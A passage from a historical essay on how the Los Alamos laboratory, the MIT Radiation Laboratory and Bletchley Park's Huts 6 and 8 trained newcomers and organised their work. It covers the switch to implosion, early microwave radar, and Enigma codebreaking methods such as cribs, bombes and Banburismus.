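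Purchasing suffered too, because buyers did not know what the laboratory was doing and so could not tell which specifications mattered. A buyer might accept plastic in place of metal when the scientist cared only about the chemical composition. Distance and wartime shortages would have caused some purchasing problems anyway, but buyers probably could not have avoided this sort of mistake without knowing more.

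The main argument against the open meetings is that at least two scientists at Los Alamos were Soviet spies. Klaus Fuchs, who came with the British scientists, passed on detailed information about the bomb's design. Theodore Hall, a Harvard graduate and the laboratory's youngest scientist, supplied information about implosion that confirmed and added to what Fuchs supplied. Neither knew that the other was a spy.

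Oppenheimer's argument that informed people are more careful does not apply to spies, who understand why the information is valuable. Even honest scientists were not always careful, and each week security patrols picked up about thirty documents left unsecured after a night's work. A spy who attended the colloquium regularly could form a fairly complete picture of the laboratory's problems and progress.

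However, Fuchs would probably have done serious damage even under stricter rules. He had worked on the theory of the bomb in Britain before he came, and a theorist had to know a good deal about the design to do his job. Still, the openness at Los Alamos very likely let the spies learn more than John Cairncross could at Bletchley, though nobody can say how much more.

### The switch to implosion in 1944

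In the summer of 1944 Segrè's group found that reactor-made plutonium would start to react before a gun could bring the pieces together. On 17 July the project abandoned the plutonium gun. Implosion was now the only way to use the plutonium from the huge new plant at Hanford, Washington, and it "looked like a long shot", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within weeks. He created two divisions to work on implosion, one under Robert Bacher for its physics and one under George Kistiakowsky for explosives. Hawkins and colleagues write that the new program "readily absorbed" the chemists and physicists who had been working on the plutonium gun, but they do not say how long any of them took to become useful. The best available dates are for the laboratory as a whole. It approved an implosion design in March 1945, about eight months after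 deciding to drop the gun, according to Atomic Archive's *Freezing Weapon Design*, and tested the bomb on 16 July, one day short of a year after that decision.

This was close to the official forecast. In August 1944 Groves had told General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, to expect implosion weapons in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. The test came about two weeks after that quarter ended.

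The year does not cleanly measure how quickly people learned unfamiliar work, because they inherited fifteen months of research from a small implosion program that had existed since April 1943. Oppenheimer also moved whole groups into the new divisions, which let many people keep their colleagues and some of their old tasks. The laboratory was still short of staff, so recruiters brought in scientists from other Manhattan Project sites. From late 1944, a rocket group at the California Institute of Technology, already experienced in wartime weapons, took on part of the engineering.

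The *Primer* can have helped only a little, since it treated implosion as a secondary option. Free discussion inside the laboratory probably mattered more. The two new divisions shared buildings, equipment and sometimes people, and each had to check that its plans would fit the final design. Each theorist was assigned to an experimental group, attended its meetings and gave advice. The work would almost certainly have gone more slowly if these exchanges had needed the sort of special permission that Groves required for visits to Chicago.

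The laboratory needed committees as well as open discussion to coordinate its work. Oppenheimer set up a technical board in July 1944, but it soon proved inadequate, and specialized committees took over. One of them, the "Cowpuncher" Committee, began meeting in March 1945 to keep the implosion work on schedule. The scholarly history *Critical assembly* emphasizes the laboratory's strong sense of mission, mixed teams, use of engineering methods and willingness to proceed by trial and error. A shared introduction to the physics would have helped those teams talk to each other, but they still had to learn much of the implosion work by doing it.

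## The first year of the MIT Radiation Laboratory

The Rad Lab was almost two and a half years old when Los Alamos opened, and its physicists had already learned radar, an unfamiliar subject, by working on it. They started with one British expert, a new British device and eight weeks to build a working radar set.

### The magnetron reaches America

Henry Tizard, a British scientific adviser, led the mission that brought the cavity magnetron to Washington in September 1940. Its members could share any British secret, and they wanted American help. Luis Alvarez, a Berkeley physicist who joined the Rad Lab that November, said in the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Luis Alvarez* (1967) that Britain had no scientists left to work on microwaves because they were busy with more immediate problems. The American Physical Society's page *MIT Radiation Laboratory* gives a shortage of manufacturing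 capacity as the reason Britain sought help. Both explanations are plausible, and if Alvarez was right, the Tizard Mission was partly an effort to recruit American scientists.

The US Army and Navy expected to learn little from British radar. On 19 September Edward "Taffy" Bowen, a Welsh physicist on the British mission, showed the magnetron to members of the Microwave Committee, which Alfred Loomis, a wealthy lawyer with his own physics laboratory, ran for the government. On 6 October engineers at Bell Laboratories in Whippany, New Jersey, ran the magnetron under Bowen's guidance and got more than 10 kilowatts of microwaves, according to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022). The best American tube at that wavelength, the klystron, produced about one watt.

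A cavity magnetron is a copper block with a hollow center and several smaller cavities opening off it. A heated rod in the middle gives off electrons, and a strong magnet bends their paths so that they circle past the openings. Their motion makes electric currents oscillate in the cavities, much as blowing across the neck of a bottle makes the air inside sound a note. The size of the cavities sets the wavelength, and a small loop of wire carries the microwaves out.

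The extra power mattered because an echo weakens with the fourth power of the target's distance. If nothing else changes, a set that can follow an aircraft out to half a mile needs 10,000 times the power to follow it out to five miles. Loomis's laboratory had already built an experimental ten-centimeter radar around a klystron, but he gave it up after learning about the magnetron.

### Recruiting the cyclotron builders

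The Microwave Committee wanted a central laboratory to develop the magnetron. Frank Jewett of Bell Laboratories proposed putting it at Bell, according to Wikipedia's *MIT Radiation Laboratory*. Bell already had engineers who understood radio, but Loomis and Vannevar Bush wanted a university, and MIT agreed on 17 October to host the laboratory. Bell might have been quicker, since choosing a university meant that most of the staff would have to learn the field first.

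Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, did much of the recruiting. *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense* (Seidel, 1992) explains that Lawrence drew on his contacts among accelerator builders. He approached Lee DuBridge, who ran the cyclotron project at the University of Rochester, to be director, and chose Alvarez and Edwin McMillan from his own laboratory in Berkeley.

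About 600 scientists came to the nuclear physics conference in Boston at the end of October. The organizers added special seminars on microwaves, so some recruits got a little instruction before they started. On 30 October about two dozen scientists signed secrecy agreements over lunch. Loomis and MIT's president, Karl Compton, told them what the laboratory would do only after they had signed. The name "Radiation Laboratory" suggested nuclear physics, a field that outsiders considered too immature to affect the war, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

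Lawrence did not expect to lose his physicists for long. Alvarez and McMillan planned to learn the latest techniques at MIT, then go home and work on radar part-time alongside their teaching and cyclotron research. Alvarez recalled that within a week or two of arriving, they saw that anyone who left for a few weeks would be hopelessly out of date. He attended only one nuclear physics seminar at MIT. In the American Institute of Physics' *Edwin McMillan* (1972), McMillan said that Lawrence had told him the work would take a few months, but that he never really believed it.

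### A working set by 6 January

The physicists divided up the radar set on 11 November and set themselves a deadline of 6 January to get it working. Seven groups took on the components and the theory, and an eighth had to fit everything together. Isidor Rabi, a physicist from Columbia University, recalled that people chose their groups as if they were picking baseball teams.

The groups depended closely on each other. A modulator sent the magnetron short bursts of high voltage, and an antenna formed the resulting microwaves into a beam. Ordinary radio tubes could not amplify the echoes directly, so the receiver mixed each echo with a steady signal from a small klystron. Mixing a 3,000-megahertz echo with a 3,030-megahertz signal, for example, produces a 30-megahertz signal that the tubes can amplify. A cathode-ray tube, like the one in an old television, then displayed the result.

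By December a primitive radar set with two dish antennas was on the roof of MIT's Building 6, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It detected the Boston skyline on 4 January, two days ahead of the deadline. One dish sent the pulses and the other received the echoes, with a screen between them. The physicists met the deadline partly because this design let them leave out a difficult component, the one that allows a single antenna to both send and receive. An airborne set would need that component because an aircraft had no room for two dishes and a screen.

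Using one antenna to send and receive was hard because it had to handle both a pulse of at least 10,000 watts and an echo of less than a billionth of a watt. Even a small part of the pulse could burn out the crystal that detected the echoes, so the receiver needed a switch to disconnect it during the pulse. The switch then had to reconnect it almost immediately, because a fighter chasing a bomber at night had to follow it to within a few hundred yards, and an echo from 300 yards away returns in less than two millionths of a second.

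Jim Lawson's team solved the problem by 10 January, using a klystron tube to protect the crystal. DuBridge telegraphed Washington, "have succeeded with one eye." According to Hackaday, the group had tracked aircraft with the single antenna by February. Alvarez, quoted in Wikipedia, later said that if pay had matched contributions to the first microwave radar, Lawson would have earned more than half of the laboratory's payroll.

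Lawson was clearly working independently within about two months of the laboratory's opening. But he was one of the few people there with a strong background in amateur radio, so his progress is a poor guide to how quickly a nuclear physicist could learn radar.

### What the physicists already knew

Alvarez thought that two kinds of experience carried over. People who built cyclotrons had worked with powerful high-frequency radio generators, which the machines used to accelerate particles. McMillan, for instance, had been planning the power supply for a new cyclotron's oscillator shortly before he left for MIT. People who built particle counters knew how to amplify very short electrical pulses and switch circuits on and off quickly. According to Alvarez, few radio engineers had thought much about pulses, which physicists needed whenever they counted particles.

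His earlier research was close to radar. In 1937 he had started switching a cyclotron's beam on and off so that he could let the fast neutrons pass and record only the slow ones. A radar set also sends out a burst and times what arrives. But each of his bursts lasted about 1/120 of a second, roughly 1,400 times as long as a radar echo takes to return from 1,000 yards. He understood the principle before he reached MIT, but he still had to learn how to build equipment fast enough for radar.

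DuBridge remembered much less overlap. In the American Institute of Physics' *Interview of Lee DuBridge* (1986), he said the microwave technology was totally unfamiliar to him and most of the others. His cyclotron used oscillators too, but they were so different that he thought the two fields shared little except the basic equations of electromagnetism. He also said his education in physics had done nothing to prepare him for radar, though he agreed that the change had not been particularly difficult.

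DuBridge was a dean as well as a physicist before the war, while Alvarez had built many of his own detectors. Both were recalling events from decades earlier. The physicists' experience with pulses and high-power radio probably saved them time on some components, but nearly all of them seem to have been beginners at microwaves.

### Bowen as a tutor

The recruits could ask Bowen for help. He had worked on radar since Robert Watson-Watt recruited him in 1935, according to Hanbury Brown, Minnett and White in *Edward George Bowen 1911-1991*. The Australian Dictionary of Biography credits him with creating the first airborne radar, which he tested successfully in September 1937. In 1938 his group worked on intercepting aircraft and detecting ships, the first two uses the Rad Lab found for its own airborne set.

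Bowen helped set the laboratory's priorities before it opened, then stayed to work with its staff. He could tell them what an airborne radar had to do and which problems his own group had met. He was much less able to give them finished solutions, because his early sets had used long waves and microwave radar needed new components.

Bowen's first successful airborne radar came about two years after his recruitment, while the Rad Lab flew its first set on 10 March 1941, four months after its groups formed. This comparison exaggerates how much faster the Americans learned, because Bowen's group had to show that airborne radar was possible. The Rad Lab began with that knowledge, the magnetron and Bowen, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

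Bowen's presence also makes the laboratory weaker evidence for learning by building a complete device. The physicists did learn that way, because connecting their parts showed them what they had missed. But Bowen's experience also kept them from pursuing bad designs for long. A group that set itself the same deadline without someone like him might have wasted much of the eight weeks.

### From the roof to the air

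The first flights used a B-18 bomber supplied by the Army Air Corps. According to Google Arts & Culture, it had a Plexiglas nose that let the radar beam through. McMillan's team improved the equipment over the next two weeks, and the improved set flew on 27 March with Bowen on board. It detected aircraft and ships, and near New London, Connecticut, it picked up surfaced submarines three miles away. Hackaday places all these detections on the first flight, which makes the work look easier than it was.

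An antenna built by the anti-aircraft gun group followed an aircraft automatically on 31 May. Its beam pointed slightly off the dish's axis and rotated around it. If the aircraft was off-center, its echo grew stronger and weaker with every turn, and motors moved the dish until the echo stayed steady. Over the summer the group mounted a four-foot dish on a machine-gun turret and started building the whole system into a truck.

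That summer, the British crystals and send-receive switches worked much better than the American ones in tests of the two countries' airborne sets. Lawson's switch had been good enough to show that one antenna would work, but the laboratory now had to improve it. Norman Ramsey, one of Rabi's students, brought British parts back from England, and the staff worked hard to match them. The tests help in judging the success of 10 January, because they were the laboratory's only way to learn how far its components fell short of the best available.

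The navigation group had started with a poor choice of wavelength. Its system, later called Loran, used pairs of radio stations that sent synchronized pulses. A ship or aircraft measured the difference between the two arrival times, which placed it on a curve on the map. A second pair gave another curve, and the craft was where the two crossed. The group first planned to use waves about ten meters long, but that summer it found that much longer waves bounced reliably off the upper atmosphere and could give accurate positions more than a thousand miles away. By September it had changed to waves of about 150 meters.

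The laboratory stopped giving priority to its first project, a radar set for night fighters, before the set reached the forces. In July 1941 Denis Robinson arrived from Britain's radar research establishment with instructions to turn the Americans towards hunting submarines. DuBridge began to phase out the night-fighter project, and by that autumn the laboratory had at least five projects for detecting ships and submarines from the air. The change was partly a sensible response to new British needs, but the recruits had spent much of their first months on a set that the forces never used in its original form.

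### The first operational result

The laboratory's first operational result is better dated to April 1942, when the B-18s were in service, than to an earlier shipboard trial. In that trial, an experimental radar on the destroyer USS *Semmes* guided the ship and three submarines into harbor through thick fog, detecting buoys that the lookouts could not see. The trial was useful to those crews, but it involved only one set, which the Navy was still testing.

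The physicists detected a submarine less than five months after the laboratory opened, but the ten B-18s did not arrive in Boston for fitting until February 1942, almost eleven months later. The staff then needed only about two months to get the aircraft into service.

Some of those eleven months went into improving components, but weak demand probably added to the delay. DuBridge recalled that when the physicists offered the armed forces a new radar, officers would reply that they had no written military requirement for it. Rabi was especially good at pounding the table until they listened. The attack on Pearl Harbor and the German submarine campaign that followed made officers easier to persuade. In January and February 1942, Army aircraft without radar flew 8,000 hours off the coast and attacked only four submarines.

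| Equipment | First successful demonstration | First use by the forces | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine-search radar | March 1941, in a B-18 | April 1942, off the US east coast | About a year |
| Anti-aircraft gun radar | May 1941, on the MIT roof | 1944, at Anzio in Italy | At least 31 months |
| Loran | June 1942, in a Navy blimp | October 1942, in the North Atlantic | 3 to 4 months |

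Some demonstrations were more advanced than others. The Loran group had worked for about 17 months before its first full-scale test, so it had solved many of its problems by then. The gun radar is the best evidence of how long manufacturing could take. In February 1942 the truck's radar measured angles to within a thousandth of the distance to the target, and guns using it with a Bell Laboratories computer shot down towed targets with as few as eight rounds. The Army ordered 1,256 sets that April, but APS dates the first use in battle to 1944.

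Copies of a working prototype often performed worse than the original, so engineers had to redesign much of the equipment for production. The manufacturers were also new to the work. A maker of automobile locks, for example, supplied the metal pipes that carried the microwaves, and the Rad Lab often had to help such firms develop their production methods. The lab used its own model shop, set up in September 1941, for small, urgent orders. Ten days after Pearl Harbor the Army ordered fifty ground radars from the shop, and five went into action in North Africa in November 1942.

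### Teaching the later arrivals

DuBridge had expected to employ 30 or 40 people. By early 1942 he had about 500, of whom no more than about 30 had been there in mid-December 1940. The staff more than doubled by the end of 1942, so at least half of them had then worked there for less than a year. Bowen could not have tutored them all, and most must have learned from colleagues who were fairly new themselves.

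New scientists seem to have learned mainly by joining a group. Louis Moose, who had graduated in electrical engineering the year before, joined the magnetron group in May 1941 and at first worked with two more experienced people. He received a great deal of direction early on and later had six to eight people in his own area, according to *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose* on ETHW, an online history of engineering. He was therefore working independently at some point during the war, but it is unclear when this began.

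Staff continued to recruit their friends. ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape* describes how Tape came from Cornell's cyclotron in February 1942 knowing nothing about radar. Robert Bacher, who later ran one of the implosion divisions at Los Alamos, had already moved from Cornell to the Rad Lab and advised him to come.

DuBridge encouraged people to share information, much as Oppenheimer did later at Los Alamos. The leaders of thirty or more groups met every week or two, and anyone could take a technical problem to Rabi. Someone building a complete set could ask the receiver group for a better receiver, and the group sometimes offered an improved one without being asked. DuBridge thought this openness contributed to the laboratory's success, and he knew of no leaks to the enemy.

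His one exception was the group working on ways to jam enemy radar, which moved to Harvard in 1942. McMillan explained that people designing countermeasures had to work without full knowledge of the radar they were trying to defeat to keep the exercise realistic.

The laboratory reorganized in March 1942, partly because it now had to prepare equipment for battle. Bowen proposed separate units for ground, ship and airborne radar, each making its own components. DuBridge instead kept the component groups together, as they wanted, and created other divisions to build complete systems, so the component and systems groups still had to cooperate. Guerlac, the laboratory's historian, thought this caused friction but also helped people educate each other.

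Physicists also had to learn from engineers. In ETHW's *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal*, O'Neal credits a colleague from industry named Gaffney with teaching him to think about the soldiers who would use the equipment. O'Neal set out to put a directional coupler, a fitting that draws off a small part of the power for testing, in every radar. He found it very hard to get designers to go into the field and see how difficult their sets were to use.

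At its peak, the laboratory had nearly 4,000 people. Most were not scientists or engineers, and they learned narrower jobs. As the draft took male technicians and mechanics, the laboratory trained women to replace them. DuBridge remembered a large number of women who did nothing but assemble electronic circuits. By the end of the war, about as many women worked in traditionally male technical jobs as in secretarial and clerical ones.

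The servicemen who used radar needed more formal teaching. The laboratory helped set up a school in Boston where they learned how radar worked and practised operating and repairing particular sets. Guyford Stever, who had joined the laboratory soon after finishing his doctorate in physics, taught radar to the armed forces, according to ETHW's *Oral-History:H. Guyford Stever*. DuBridge thought the training was essential because an untrained man with a radar set in an airplane would not have known what to do with it, especially if something went wrong.

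## Dividing codebreaking so that novices could contribute: Huts 6 and 8

A physicist at the Rad Lab worked on one part of a radar set but still had to invent things. At Bletchley, Gordon Welchman divided the work on Enigma into much smaller steps. Most of the people who handled army and air force messages in Hut 6 sorted, plugged in wires, typed and checked, and never broke a cipher. Some were doing useful work within a couple of weeks.

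### How Enigma worked

Enigma looked like an old-fashioned typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps. According to Copeland's *Enigma*, pressing a key sent current through a plug-board, which swapped some pairs of letters, and then through three wheels with scrambled wiring. The current returned through the wheels by a different path and lit a lamp. The right-hand wheel moved one place at every keystroke and sometimes moved its neighbor, so pressing O eight times might light Q, M, P, W, A, J, Y and R. An assistant wrote down the lit letters, and a radio operator sent them in Morse code.

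The machine was reversible. If the receiver set up an Enigma in the same way and typed the enciphered letters, the letters of the original message lit up. The wiring that made this possible also meant that no letter could be enciphered as itself, which helped the codebreakers a great deal.

The day's key specified the wheels and their order, the position of a lettered ring on each wheel, and the plug-board connections. Every station in a network used the same key for the day. Operators chose a different starting position for each message and sent it in disguised form at the beginning of the message. There were more than a thousand million million ways to set up a machine with three wheels. But anyone who recovered the key could work out the starting positions just as the intended receiver did, and type out every message the network had sent that day. The hard problem, finding the key, therefore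 came up only once a day for each network, so a few codebreakers could keep a large number of typists busy with the easy work of deciphering its hundreds of messages.

### What the Polish codebreakers handed over

The Polish Cipher Bureau had organized its work this way since 1933. Marian Rejewski, one of three mathematicians who had taken the bureau's cryptology course a few years earlier, worked out the wiring of the Enigma's wheels with the help of key tables that the French had obtained from a German agent. Once he and his colleagues could find the daily keys, about half a dozen clerks in a separate room deciphered the messages on copies of the machine. Early in 1938 the bureau was reading about 75 percent of the Enigma messages it intercepted.

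The Germans changed their procedures that September, and the Poles devised two new methods within weeks. One used an electromechanical machine, the *bomba*. The other used stacks of perforated sheets, in which light shone through wherever a setting was consistent with all the messages. In December the Germans began choosing their three wheels from a set of five, which raised the number of possible wheel orders from 6 to 60. The Poles soon worked out the wiring of the new wheels but could not make enough equipment to use it. They could read army and air force messages only when the Germans happened to choose the original three wheels, about one day in ten.

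In July 1939 Polish codebreakers met their British and French counterparts at Pyry, near Warsaw, and showed them everything they had, including the wiring and a copy of the machine. Dillwyn Knox had been unable to work out how the plug-board connected to the wheels. The Germans had wired it in alphabetical order. A second copy of Enigma reached London on 16 August. Copeland thinks that, without the Poles, Bletchley might not have had the wiring until British forces captured several machines in Norway in May 1940, so the Poles' help probably saved about ten months.

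It also left a lot of manual work. Each sheet needed about 1,000 precisely placed holes, and each wheel order needed 26 sheets, so a set for all 60 orders had 1,560 sheets and about 1.5 million holes. Bletchley had made two complete sets by January 1940 and sent one to the Polish codebreakers, who had escaped to France. The Poles made the first break of wartime messages in the middle of that month, and Bletchley followed a few days later. To use their method, the Poles had mainly lacked people and equipment, which Britain could supply.

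### Welchman's plan

Welchman arrived in September 1939, and Knox soon sent him to another building to study call signs, the short codes that identified radio stations. Welchman (1986) recalled in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* that nobody told him about the perforated sheets. He reinvented them, much to Knox's disgust, and only then learned that his colleagues were already making them. Compartmentalization had wasted his time, but studying call signs had shown him that the messages came from a whole communications system, and that one key would open all of a network's messages for a day.

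Gordon Welchman's plan linked five activities: intercepting messages, analyzing where they came from, finding the keys, decoding the messages and extracting intelligence. Edward Travis, Bletchley's deputy head, got the plan approved, and he and Welchman began hiring before Hut 6 had broken any wartime keys.

Welchman later argued that Bletchley might never have got much intelligence from Enigma if it had waited. At the start of May 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering each message's starting position twice, which made the sheets useless for nearly every network. By then Hut 6 had a trained team and a supply of sorted messages. From 20 May it was reading air force messages again by exploiting operators' lazy habits, partly through John Herivel's idea. The first bombe with Welchman's improvement arrived in August.

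He was probably right about the early hiring, because a team hired after 1 May would have had to learn the work just when the hut had lost its main method. But he was defending his own plan, and he misdated the German change. He placed it after the invasion of France began on 10 May, while Copeland and the hut's own history both put it before.

### One message through Hut 6

In 1944 and 1945, Hut 6 received 3,000 to 4,000 messages a day, according to *Procedure Used in Machine Decoding*, a report by the 6812th Signal Security Detachment, an American unit that worked with the hut. Radio operators in Britain, on the Continent and in the Middle East took the messages down by ear. They needed fast and accurate Morse, which probably took months to learn, but no knowledge of German or Enigma. Because the messages on every network looked like gibberish, the hut also had to tell the intercept stations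 which networks to follow. *The History of Hut 6*, the hut's official history, records 200 receiving sets in use in December 1941 and 600 by mid-1944.

Messages went first to the Registration Room, where staff used the unenciphered details at the top, such as the call signs and the time, to identify each message's network and list it. Helene Aldwinckle, a new graduate from Aberdeen, joined this room in the summer of 1942 and immediately began sorting messages and looking for repetitions in the call signs. She had never worked on codes and remembered that there was a great deal to learn, but her first useful task probably came within days. After at least a year in registration she was running a course for new arrivals, and she later moved to the Quiet Room, which handled difficult, non-routine problems. This is a reasonable sign that she was working independently, but she may not have been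 typical, because she was one of four women in her group whom the Foreign Office had appointed to a higher grade.

The next step required the most knowledge. A team called the Watch chose a message and guessed part of its German text, a guess known as a crib. They had to know German and the habits of particular German units. In October 1942, for example, they noticed that a weather report from Kraków always ended with the times of sunrise and sunset. *The History of Hut 6* explains that they could calculate these times from the Nautical Almanac, which gave them about 50 letters of likely text.

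They then had to place the crib against the enciphered letters, using the rule that no letter stands for itself. Suppose the enciphered text begins QFWTPELKM and the crib is WETTER, "weather". If the crib starts under the Q, a T falls under a T, so that position is impossible. Moving it one place along puts another T under a T, and moving it two places puts a W under a W. The fourth position has no clash:

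| Enciphered text | T | P | E | L | K | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crib | W | E | T | T | E | R |

A beginner could learn this test in minutes. It ruled out more wrong positions when the crib was longer. A wrong position survives the test about 79 percent of the time with a six-letter crib, but only about 14 percent with a 50-letter crib. Thinking of a good crib was much harder, and there are no figures for how long newcomers took to do it well. The hut did not prepare a training syllabus until 1943.

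The Watch passed its guesses to the Machine Room, which turned each one into a "menu", a diagram showing which letters the crib connected. In the example above, T connects to W, E and L, and E also connects to P and K. One member of the room told Bletchley Park that making menus was "very like crosswords". Real menus needed longer cribs, because six letters would leave far too many possible settings.

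Ailsa Maxwell joined the Machine Room in the autumn of 1943, after starting an economics degree, and had two weeks' training. She made menus and tested the results from the bombes. To test a result, she set up a copy of Enigma and typed in part of the message. She knew no German but could easily see whether the output was nonsense. Two weeks is therefore a fair estimate of how long a recruit to this room took to start useful work, though it rests on one person's memory.

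### Running the bombes

The bombes were mostly at other sites, and members of the Women's Royal Naval Service, the Wrens, operated most of the British ones. The operators fitted drums that stood in for Enigma's wheels and connected the cables according to the menu. The bombe then ran through the possible wheel positions for a given wheel order and stopped when it found one that did not contradict the menu. Betty Flavell, who worked at Eastcote in west London, recalled in Google Arts & Culture's *The women of Bletchley Park* that a bent wire in a drum could cause a short circuit, so the Wrens spent ages straightening wires with tweezers.

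When the bombe stopped, a checker followed the menu to see whether the result made sense. The American unit at Eastcote, the US 6812 Division, gave its checkers a table of examples, which appears in the unit's report. In one example, the first letter leads to a second, but the second leads back to a different letter. This contradiction should not have stopped the bombe, so the checker was to inform a technician. Other examples show an error in the checking or a stop that could be right. The checker only had to find the matching pattern, without the thorough understanding of the plug-board needed to write the table.

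If the stop passed, the checker phoned in the details and a supervisor sent them to Hut 6. Once the Machine Room had confirmed the rest of the key, the operators heard that the job was "up", cleared the machine and began another menu. Nobody told them what was in the messages. One operator told Bletchley Park that she first learned from a radio program, many years later, that the Watch used to cheer when a good result came in.

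According to BCS's *Recruitment and training*, many future operators had stayed at school past the minimum leaving age or had passed entrance exams, and almost all came from middle-class families. This suggests the navy chose people who learned easily, but it does not show that the job required such people.

The best figures on how operators improved come from an American unit, the 6812th Signal Security Detachment (1945), which dates its operations from 1 February 1944. On 7 May it had only one bombe running, and its operators, checkers and repairmen were still training. A week later it was averaging 32 runs per machine per day. By 6 May 1945 it had ten bombes and was averaging 73.3 runs per machine per day.

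The operators also made fewer mistakes in proportion to their work. Throughout the year, they had to repeat between 5.2 and 8.5 runs per machine per day because of errors. These repeats made up at least 16 percent of the work at 32 runs a day, but at most 12 percent at 73 runs. The operators could do the job within about three months of the unit's start, but took much longer to do it quickly.

By the end, the Americans' output was about 38 percent higher than that of the British crews, who had been running bombes for years, according to one page of the 6812th Signal Security Detachment's records. Another page gives roughly 25 percent. Either figure suggests that crews gained about as much from their first year of practice as from four years. However, the unit was reporting on its own success, and the comparison does not account for differences in the machines or the jobs.

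British crews improved too. Each standard bombe in action made about 37 runs a day in September 1943 and 47 in October 1944, calculated from the monthly totals in *The History of Hut 6*. The history credits better communication between sections, and says the statistics helped people notice delays and change their routines. Some of the lost time had been between steps, so more training in any one job would not have recovered it.

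### Decoding and translation

After the Machine Room confirmed a key, the key went to the Decoding Room, where typists set up machines that worked like Enigma and typed out the network's messages. A trained typist already had the main skill and could probably start after a short introduction. The decoded text went back through the Watch on its way out, because one day's messages helped find cribs for the next.

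Hut 3 then did the work that beginners could not easily do. According to Codes and Ciphers, its staff sorted the decoded messages by urgency, corrected garbled German, translated the text and added notes. Military, naval and air advisers drafted the signals to commanders and attributed the information to a fictional "source". A recruit needed good German before arriving and then had to learn the enemy's abbreviations and organization.

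Hut 3's work required different skills from codebreaking. Simkin's *Bletchley Park* quotes Oliver Lawn, a Hut 6 codebreaker, as saying that he could read the messages, but they were so full of jargon that they "would mean nothing" to him. Lawn could do his job without learning Hut 3's, which made both jobs quicker to learn.

The system scaled well. *The History of Hut 6* records 79 broken keys in one month of 1941 and 945 in one month of 1944. Much of the increase came from having more bombes. Bletchley had only five in June 1941 and about 200 by the end of the war. But it also needed people to prepare menus, run the bombes and type out the results.

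### Banburismus

Hut 8 faced a harder problem. German naval operators chose three wheels from eight, which gave 336 possible orders. They also disguised each message's starting position a second time, using printed tables that replaced letters in pairs. By the end of 1939 Turing had worked out how this system operated, but Hut 8 could not use his discovery without the tables. In March 1941 the Royal Navy captured a month of daily keys from a German trawler, and the hut used them to reconstruct the tables. That June, with more captured keys, it was decoding messages within an hour of receiving them. The delay before then is a poor measure of how quickly its staff learned, because they were waiting for captured documents.

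When Hut 8 had no captured keys, it needed bombes, but there were far too few to test all 336 wheel orders for every crib. In 1939, on the night he solved the starting-position system, Turing had also invented a way to narrow down the wheel orders. His colleagues called it Banburismus because they compared messages on long sheets of paper printed in the town of Banbury.

The method relied on finding two messages that operators had enciphered with the wheels passing through the same positions. If the sheets were correctly aligned, Enigma had enciphered the two letters in each column the same way, so wherever the German letters matched, the enciphered letters matched too. German uses some letters much more often than others, so two stretches of German match more often than random letters do. Patrick Mahon, who joined Hut 8 in 1941 and later led it, wrote in 1945 that naval German matched about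 once in 17 letters, compared with once in 26 for random letters.

Clerks punched each message into its own sheet, using the position of each hole to record a letter. They laid one sheet over another and slid it along, and light showed through wherever both messages had the same letter in the same column, as Google Arts & Culture describes. They counted the holes that lined up at each position.

Turing measured the evidence in *bans*, also named after Banbury. One ban multiplies the odds by ten, and a deciban is a tenth of a ban. The score for an observation is ten times the logarithm of how much more likely it is with a correct alignment than with a wrong one:

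- A match scores 10 × log₁₀(26/17), or about +1.85 decibans.
- A mismatch scores 10 × log₁₀((16/17)/(25/26)), or about −0.09 decibans.

Suppose 100 pairs of letters contain nine matches. The matches add 16.6 decibans and the 91 mismatches subtract 8.5, leaving about 8.1. This multiplies the odds in favor of the alignment by about 6.5, so even odds would become about 6.5 to 1.

Usually it was much less likely than that. Once Hut 8 had the letter-pair tables, it could pick out messages whose starting positions differed only on the right-hand wheel. One message could then begin up to 25 places before or after the other, giving 50 possible alignments. If one of them must be right and all are equally likely, the odds against any particular one start at 49 to 1. Nine matches reduce them to about 7.5 to 1 against. An alignment would need nearly 17 decibans of evidence to be more likely right than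 wrong.

A scoring table saved the clerks from doing any of these calculations. This simplified one uses Mahon's two rates:

| Matches in 100 letters | Score in decibans | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (about average for a wrong alignment) | −1.5 | Divided by 1.4 |
| 6 (about average for a correct one) | +2.3 | Multiplied by 1.7 |
| 9 | +8.1 | Multiplied by 6.5 |
| 12 | +14.0 | Multiplied by 25 |

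A clerk could count holes and look up a score without knowing German or probability. But a typical correct alignment of 100 letters scored only about two decibans, so few pairs of messages were conclusive on their own. The experts had to combine many weak results, check that they did not contradict each other, and decide when the total was high enough to justify time on a bombe.

The alignments helped to identify the wheels because a notch on the right-hand wheel made the middle wheel move at a particular point. If one message began before that point and the other after it, their middle wheels were in different positions and the extra matches disappeared. The experts could therefore find the notch by seeing which alignments worked. The first five wheels had notches in different places, so the notch's position often revealed which wheel was on the right. The three extra naval wheels had the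 same notch positions as each other, so they were harder to tell apart. On a good day, the method cut the 336 wheel orders to a handful, and even on a poor day it usually left no more than about 60, which saved at least 80 percent of the bombe time.

Hut 8 used Banburismus until September 1943, when it had enough bombes to do without it. The experts did not need much formal training in statistics either. Shiu (2024) notes in *The Legacy of Bletchley Park on UK Mathematics* that Turing and his colleague Jack Good had less training in the subject and approached it with fresh eyes. Most British statisticians at the time disliked updating the odds on a hypothesis as evidence came in. Not knowing the profession's objections may have helped Turing and Good, although both were exceptionally good mathematicians.

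### Turing's treatise

People could not learn to be experts from scoring tables. In 1940 Turing wrote a long treatise on Enigma, which colleagues called the "Prof's Book". It explained the machine, the bombe and how he had worked out the naval system for disguising starting positions. He seems to have intended it at least partly for training. Joan Clarke, who had joined the hut that June, recalled acting as a guinea pig to test whether his explanations and worked examples made sense.

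The treatise served a similar purpose to Robert Serber's *Primer* at Los Alamos, but Turing recorded methods as well as results. A new mathematician could follow how he had reasoned from a set of messages instead of waiting for him to explain it. It probably saved Turing time too, since he was the hut's authority on theory. The amount of time it saved is unknown, and the treatise would have been far too difficult for most of the clerks.

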